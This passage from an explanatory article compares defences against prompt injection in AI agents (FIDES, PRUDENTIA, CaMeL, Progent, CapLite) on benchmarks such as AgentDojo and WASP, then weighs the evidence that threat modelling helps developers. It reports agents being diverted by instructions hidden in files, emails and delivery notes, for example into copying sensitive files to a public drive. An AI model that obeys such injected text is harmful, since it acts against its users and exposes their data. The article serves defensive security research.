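| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The ordinary agent completed about 82% of tasks, the same agent with rules 41%, and FIDES 52%, with each setting weighted by its number of tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The rules are supposed to prevent this when a stranger may have written the file.

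The zeros depend partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer has no list of future attacks, so they have to find out which fields strangers can write to. If the shop forgot to mark its delivery notes as untrusted, FIDES would let through an attack hidden in them, even while enforcing its rules correctly.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules, but the researchers rejected them after reading the transcripts. In some rejected cases, code had blocked the action, or the rules allowed it. In others, the attack changed only the text of an answer, though someone who receives a false answer might still consider the attack successful.

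### Counting the approvals

Comparing these systems with an unrestricted agent may exaggerate their drawbacks, because many real products ask the user to approve anything important. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how many tasks an agent can complete without asking for approval.

With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval before every important action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1%, because it needed approval only when an action broke a rule. PRUDENTIA, a newer version that tells the planning model about the rules, completed 59.1%.

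When agents could ask for approval as often as they liked, the differences in task completion were small. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals. The rules can therefore save users a lot of work compared with approving every action.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving each job, but a user who misses a malicious eleventh job approves that too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch every attack shown to them, which is optimistic, especially when people are busy.

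On another benchmark, WASP, attacks diverted ordinary browser agents 14.6% to 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and website. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which also completed at least as many tasks, probably because it never saw the distracting instructions. With o3-mini on a simulated Reddit, it completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary agent. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do, whereas an agent that answers customers' questions usually does.

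### Where separation works less well

*INFUSE* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for agents that issue operating system commands. It tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, another system that restricts an agent's privileges, on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task. In nine of the ten comparisons, the defence made no statistically distinguishable difference to the attacks' success rate. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which usefulness was measured.

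The researchers adapted the two systems themselves and don't claim that the result applies to every version. The setting may explain much of the result. A refund tool does one thing, so it's easy to write a rule for it, but a few ordinary commands can do almost anything. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent is allowed only to find and move files, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

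CaMeL's own code also has to be correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is hard to check before it runs, and suggests a simpler language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* adds formal checks of the plan before it runs.

*CapLite* (2026) adapts the approach to small models, which are worse at writing programs. Its rules require the parts of a tool call that carry authority, such as a payment's recipient, to come from the user's request. When the researchers removed the component that checks this, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, including some on each of the eight models. The agents also completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, so the check caused part of the lost usefulness.

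### Does the analysis itself help?

These experiments test designs but not the process of choosing one. No published study seems to compare AI products whose developers did a security analysis with similar products whose developers didn't.

The closest thing to a test of whether security analysis helps is a small study, Gore's (2026) *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*. Gore drew up a threat model for coding agents and used it to choose protections, including a sandbox, a scanner for skills and limits on tools, then ran 23 tests on agents with and without them. An agent with the protections built in scored 100% after adjustments, matching the best protected commercial agent. But the tests checked only that each protection worked at a basic level, and they came from the same OWASP list of risks as the threat model, so they couldn't reveal a threat that the list had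 missed.

Evidence from ordinary security work is somewhat better. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes teaching threat modelling to 25 people who defended New York City's computer systems in 2017. The participants proposed 147 protective measures, of which 64% were new to the organisation. Over the next 120 days, the measures the city adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to fixes for three flaws in public servers.

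That is a useful result for about two hours of training and practice per person. But there was no comparison group, so we don't know how many of those attacks the city would have stopped anyway. The participants were volunteers defending existing systems, so the benefit could differ for developers designing a product.

Other studies measure how many threats people find. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) describes experiments on STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat. The experiments measured precision (the share of reported threats that are real), recall (the share of real threats that people find) and how quickly people work. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a product's threats. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*,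 avoid this problem by using applications with deliberately planted flaws. This lets researchers compare methods, but developers still have to act on the threats they find.

There is good evidence that limits on what a model can do often stop attacks, and researchers have measured the drawbacks of these limits. It is less certain that a security analysis leads developers to choose the right limits, or that they wouldn't have chosen them anyway. A developer could copy the refund assistant's design without drawing a diagram, but someone has to work out that customers write the delivery notes, and no tested system does this automatically.

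Reviewing the 78 Berryville risks at ten minutes each would take a small team 13 hours, and McGraw and colleagues call their list "somewhat dauntingly large". Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that protections add complexity, slow products down and create work for reviewers. The effort makes sense for an assistant that can give away money, but probably not for one that only sorts messages by topic. A team could start by listing the assistant's tools and the worst thing each can do, and stop early if nothing serious turns up.

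Lists of threats also go out of date. Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning in 2019, and their list has no entry for prompt injection, which got its name three years later. A team that followed the list exactly could have missed the main threat to the refund assistant. The table of who can write what goes out of date more slowly because it describes the shop rather than the latest attacks. The team still has to update it whenever the assistant gets a new tool or source of data. For example, if the shop lets the first model read product reviews, anyone who can post a review belongs in the table.
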